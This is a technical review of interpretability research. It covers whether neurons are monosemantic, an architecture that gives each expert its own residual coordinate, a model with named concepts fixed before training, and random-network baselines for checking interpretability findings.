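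### Are neurons legible after all?

These results go against what most of the field has believed for several years. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts, in combinations that rarely interfere. If that is right, we can infer almost nothing about one concept from the others that share its neuron, and researchers have to separate them with a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

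In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped to find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in neurons from which later layers could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

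He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. They did not combine unrelated things, which superposition would predict.

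He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata gives rough figures for neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one considers "one thing". An automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% and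 1.7% figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much networks have changed.

If raters judged relatedness blind, that second choice would arguably worry me less for the image models than it does here. A determined reader can connect almost any two topics through a chain of small steps, and the longer the chain is allowed to be, the less "recursive generalization" rules out. Checkpoints offer a good test because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order during training. Cammarata says that they do wherever he has looked. Another test would be to show raters pairs of triggers, some from the same neuron and some from different ones, and ask which pairs belong together.

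Tigges and colleagues report some of the measurements missing from the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The loss therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

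inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 open models, fixing the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone trying to explain a particular answer has to deal with the number and not the share. A one-line description of each of 286,000 neurons is still far more than a person can read.

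Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors thinks models compress many features into the residual stream by giving them almost perpendicular directions, but don't do the same in the neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, so 100 other features active at equal strength would shift a feature's coordinate by roughly 10/64, or 16% of its strength. With 1,000 of them, the shift would be about 49%. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be fairly readable while the residual stream, where researchers make most of their edits, is not.

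### Giving each expert its own coordinate

Mankash and colleagues tried to make the residual stream's own axes readable by changing the architecture. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each layer adds together full-length vectors from the chosen experts, so every expert can write to every coordinate. In a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), each expert still reads the whole activation but writes to only one coordinate, which no other expert in that layer can change. The main model has 768 coordinates and 768 experts in each of its 19 layers, and a router picks 38 of them for each token.

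The researchers trained this model, an ordinary "dense" one and a standard mixture of experts on 10 billion tokens of science and code. They then scored 100 coordinates per layer of what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream:

| Coordinates | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense model, randomly rotated | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
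| Standard mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| MoWE, randomly rotated | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The rotation replaces the axes with arbitrary ones and keeps all the information. It made no difference for the dense model, so that model's own axes are no easier to describe than random directions. This doesn't contradict the Goodfire work, because these axes are entries of the residual stream, not neurons inside the blocks. In the MoWE model, rotation lowered specificity from 0.523 to 0.384, so that model's own axes are easier to describe than random directions.

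The first column shows that descriptions fitted their own coordinates about equally well in every model, with the standard mixture of experts scoring higher than MoWE. All of MoWE's lead over the standard mixture, and most of its lead over the dense model, comes from the second column, where descriptions borrowed from other coordinates fitted badly. MoWE's coordinates are much more distinct from one another than the dense model's, but their descriptions are only slightly more accurate.

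Sparsity may explain much of this. The two rows with the lowest borrowed scores are those with only 38 coordinates or features active at a time. When few coordinates are active on any token, two of them seldom share their strongest passages, so a description of one is less likely to fit the other. This helps readers, but a coordinate could still respond to several unrelated things.

MoWE's greater readability came with a much higher loss on new text than the standard mixture's (2.417 compared with 2.22), although the standard mixture also had about a third more parameters. MoWE did slightly better than the dense model, whose loss was 2.452. The description scores come from one checkpoint of each kind and one judge model, with no human readers.

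### Right angles and rectangles

Mankash and colleagues tested whether the described coordinates affect the output by tracing one prediction. After "A right angle is 90", the MoWE model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.715. The researchers had already finalized descriptions for nearly all 14,592 coordinates, so the example could not influence the wording. They selected four coordinates, in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, described as numeric literals, measurement numbers, quantity and measurement, and measurements and distances.

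Setting all four coordinates to zero lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79. As a control, the researchers zeroed 1,000 other groups of four, formed by swapping each original coordinate for another active one from the same layer. Only 5% of these groups lowered the logit by more than 0.148, and none lowered it as much as the original four did (p = 0.001). Unlike the random features in the truth-probe study, these controls were all active.

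But the probability of "degrees" fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. If the drop of 1.79 had affected only that token's logit, its probability would have fallen to about 0.30. So the logits of the other tokens must also have fallen, by about 1.58 taken together, and "degrees" lost only about 0.21 relative to them. Most of the effect was a general shift that leaves the prediction unchanged. The control groups would be more informative if the comparison used log-odds, which such shifts do not affect.

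The four coordinates also had an advantage over the control groups, because Mankash and colleagues chose them partly for their effects on one another and on "degrees". The researchers acknowledge that their p-values don't correct for this selection.

In a second edit, the researchers took the seven largest positive coordinate values from the right-angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them to the run on "A rectangle has four". The top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees", which had ranked 166th. None of 500 sets of other coordinates with the same layers and values produced this change. But the edit suppressed the old answer more effectively than it promoted the new one. The probability of "sides" fell from 0.226 to 0.007, while "degrees" reached only 0.098, leaving about 90% of the probability on other words.

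The descriptions were most useful in a third experiment, on refusal. The researchers stored seven coordinate values from a prompt that ended in a partial apology and added them to 100 requests for help with explosives, each followed by "I am". In all 100 cases, the next word became one that can begin a refusal, compared with an average of 6.8 cases for random sets of coordinates. Six of the seven descriptions concern auxiliary verbs, negation and similar function words. This suggests the edit mainly makes the model continue "I am" with "not", which isn't the same as making it refuse the request. The researchers did not test what the model would write after that word.

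### Concepts named before training

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by choosing the descriptions before training the model. Their company, Guide Labs, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. It then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to predict the labels as well as the text.

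The concepts sit in a layer between the transformer and the final output step. In outline, the activation there is a sum of three parts, known concepts with names, unknown ones that the model discovers for itself, and a remainder. Because the output step is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ c_i (e_i·u_y) + unknown part + remainder

where c_i is the strength of concept i, e_i is its vector, and u_y is the output vector for y. If a concept has strength 2 and its vector has a dot product of 0.5 with u_y, it adds exactly 1 to the logit. No probe or autoencoder gives such an exact account, since each of them only approximates the model.

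The account is exact only from the concept layer onwards. The transformer that computes the strengths is as hard to interpret as any other, and much of a model's prediction could still come from the unnamed parts. Guide Labs reports that the share passing through concepts rises with scale. An edit to a concept acts directly on the output, as Ding and Zhang's edits to Qwen's last layer did, so we should expect it to change the next words, and that change is weak evidence about whether earlier layers used that concept.

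A name from a tagging pipeline may mean nothing to a reader, so the company ran a human study of its concept library. Annotators judged a sample of the concepts, and the first phase measured how well they agreed and how coherent the concepts were. The analysis used an ordinal mixed model, a regression for ratings on an ordered scale that can allow for some raters being stricter than others. Human ratings are a valuable addition because most work on describing coordinates relies on a language model as the judge. However, annotators can agree on what a concept means even when the coordinate trained to represent it responds to something else, so checking the coordinate requires a separate test on new text.

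Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer holds 4% of the model's parameters. If the gap in scores and the layer's share of parameters stay small in larger models, as Guide Labs' scaling experiments suggest, performance will be a weak reason not to build models this way.

### The dead salmon

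In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions shown, because they had run a standard analysis on thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its usual methods find plausible explanations even in networks that have learned nothing.

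The paper's example is a copy of BERT with random weights. Many components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations would arise by chance, since 200 unrelated tests at that level give about ten false positives. A standard correction removes these false positives.

The probe is a harder case because it also predicted sentiment better than chance when trained on the random network's activations. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still pick up the traces of a word like "terrible". The activations contain the information, but the network did nothing to extract it. Researchers have also got positive results on untrained networks from autoencoder features and distributed alignment search, which relies on edits.

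The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. With B copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies are enough to reach the 5% level, because the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A probe's 90% accuracy is unimpressive if probes on random copies reach 88%, even when the chance rate is 50%.

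The right comparison depends on the claim, and random weights are only one option. Rotating the activations tests whether particular axes are special, as in the MoWE study. Shuffling the labels tests whether the labels matter, as Shih and colleagues did for authority. Resetting a single block tests whether that block's training contributes, and comparing with an early checkpoint tests whether later training does. Several of these tests take no more than one run of the model, so the compute they need is not a good reason to omit them.

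The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, and I think that is fair, because passing it only rules out the idea that there is nothing to find. Several incompatible explanations may still fit equally well. With probes, this often happens because the data don't settle which direction is right. For example, equally accurate truth probes in Gemma used different features. With edits, it happens more often because the model has several routes to the same answer. The model still predicted "degrees" after all four coordinates were removed, so an explanation of the right-angle prompt that named only those four would be incomplete. When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty.

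Choosing the simplest explanation instead often doesn't settle the matter, according to the paper, because many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and minimal. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Cammarata presents his essay this way, as a working hypothesis, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test its 90% figure.
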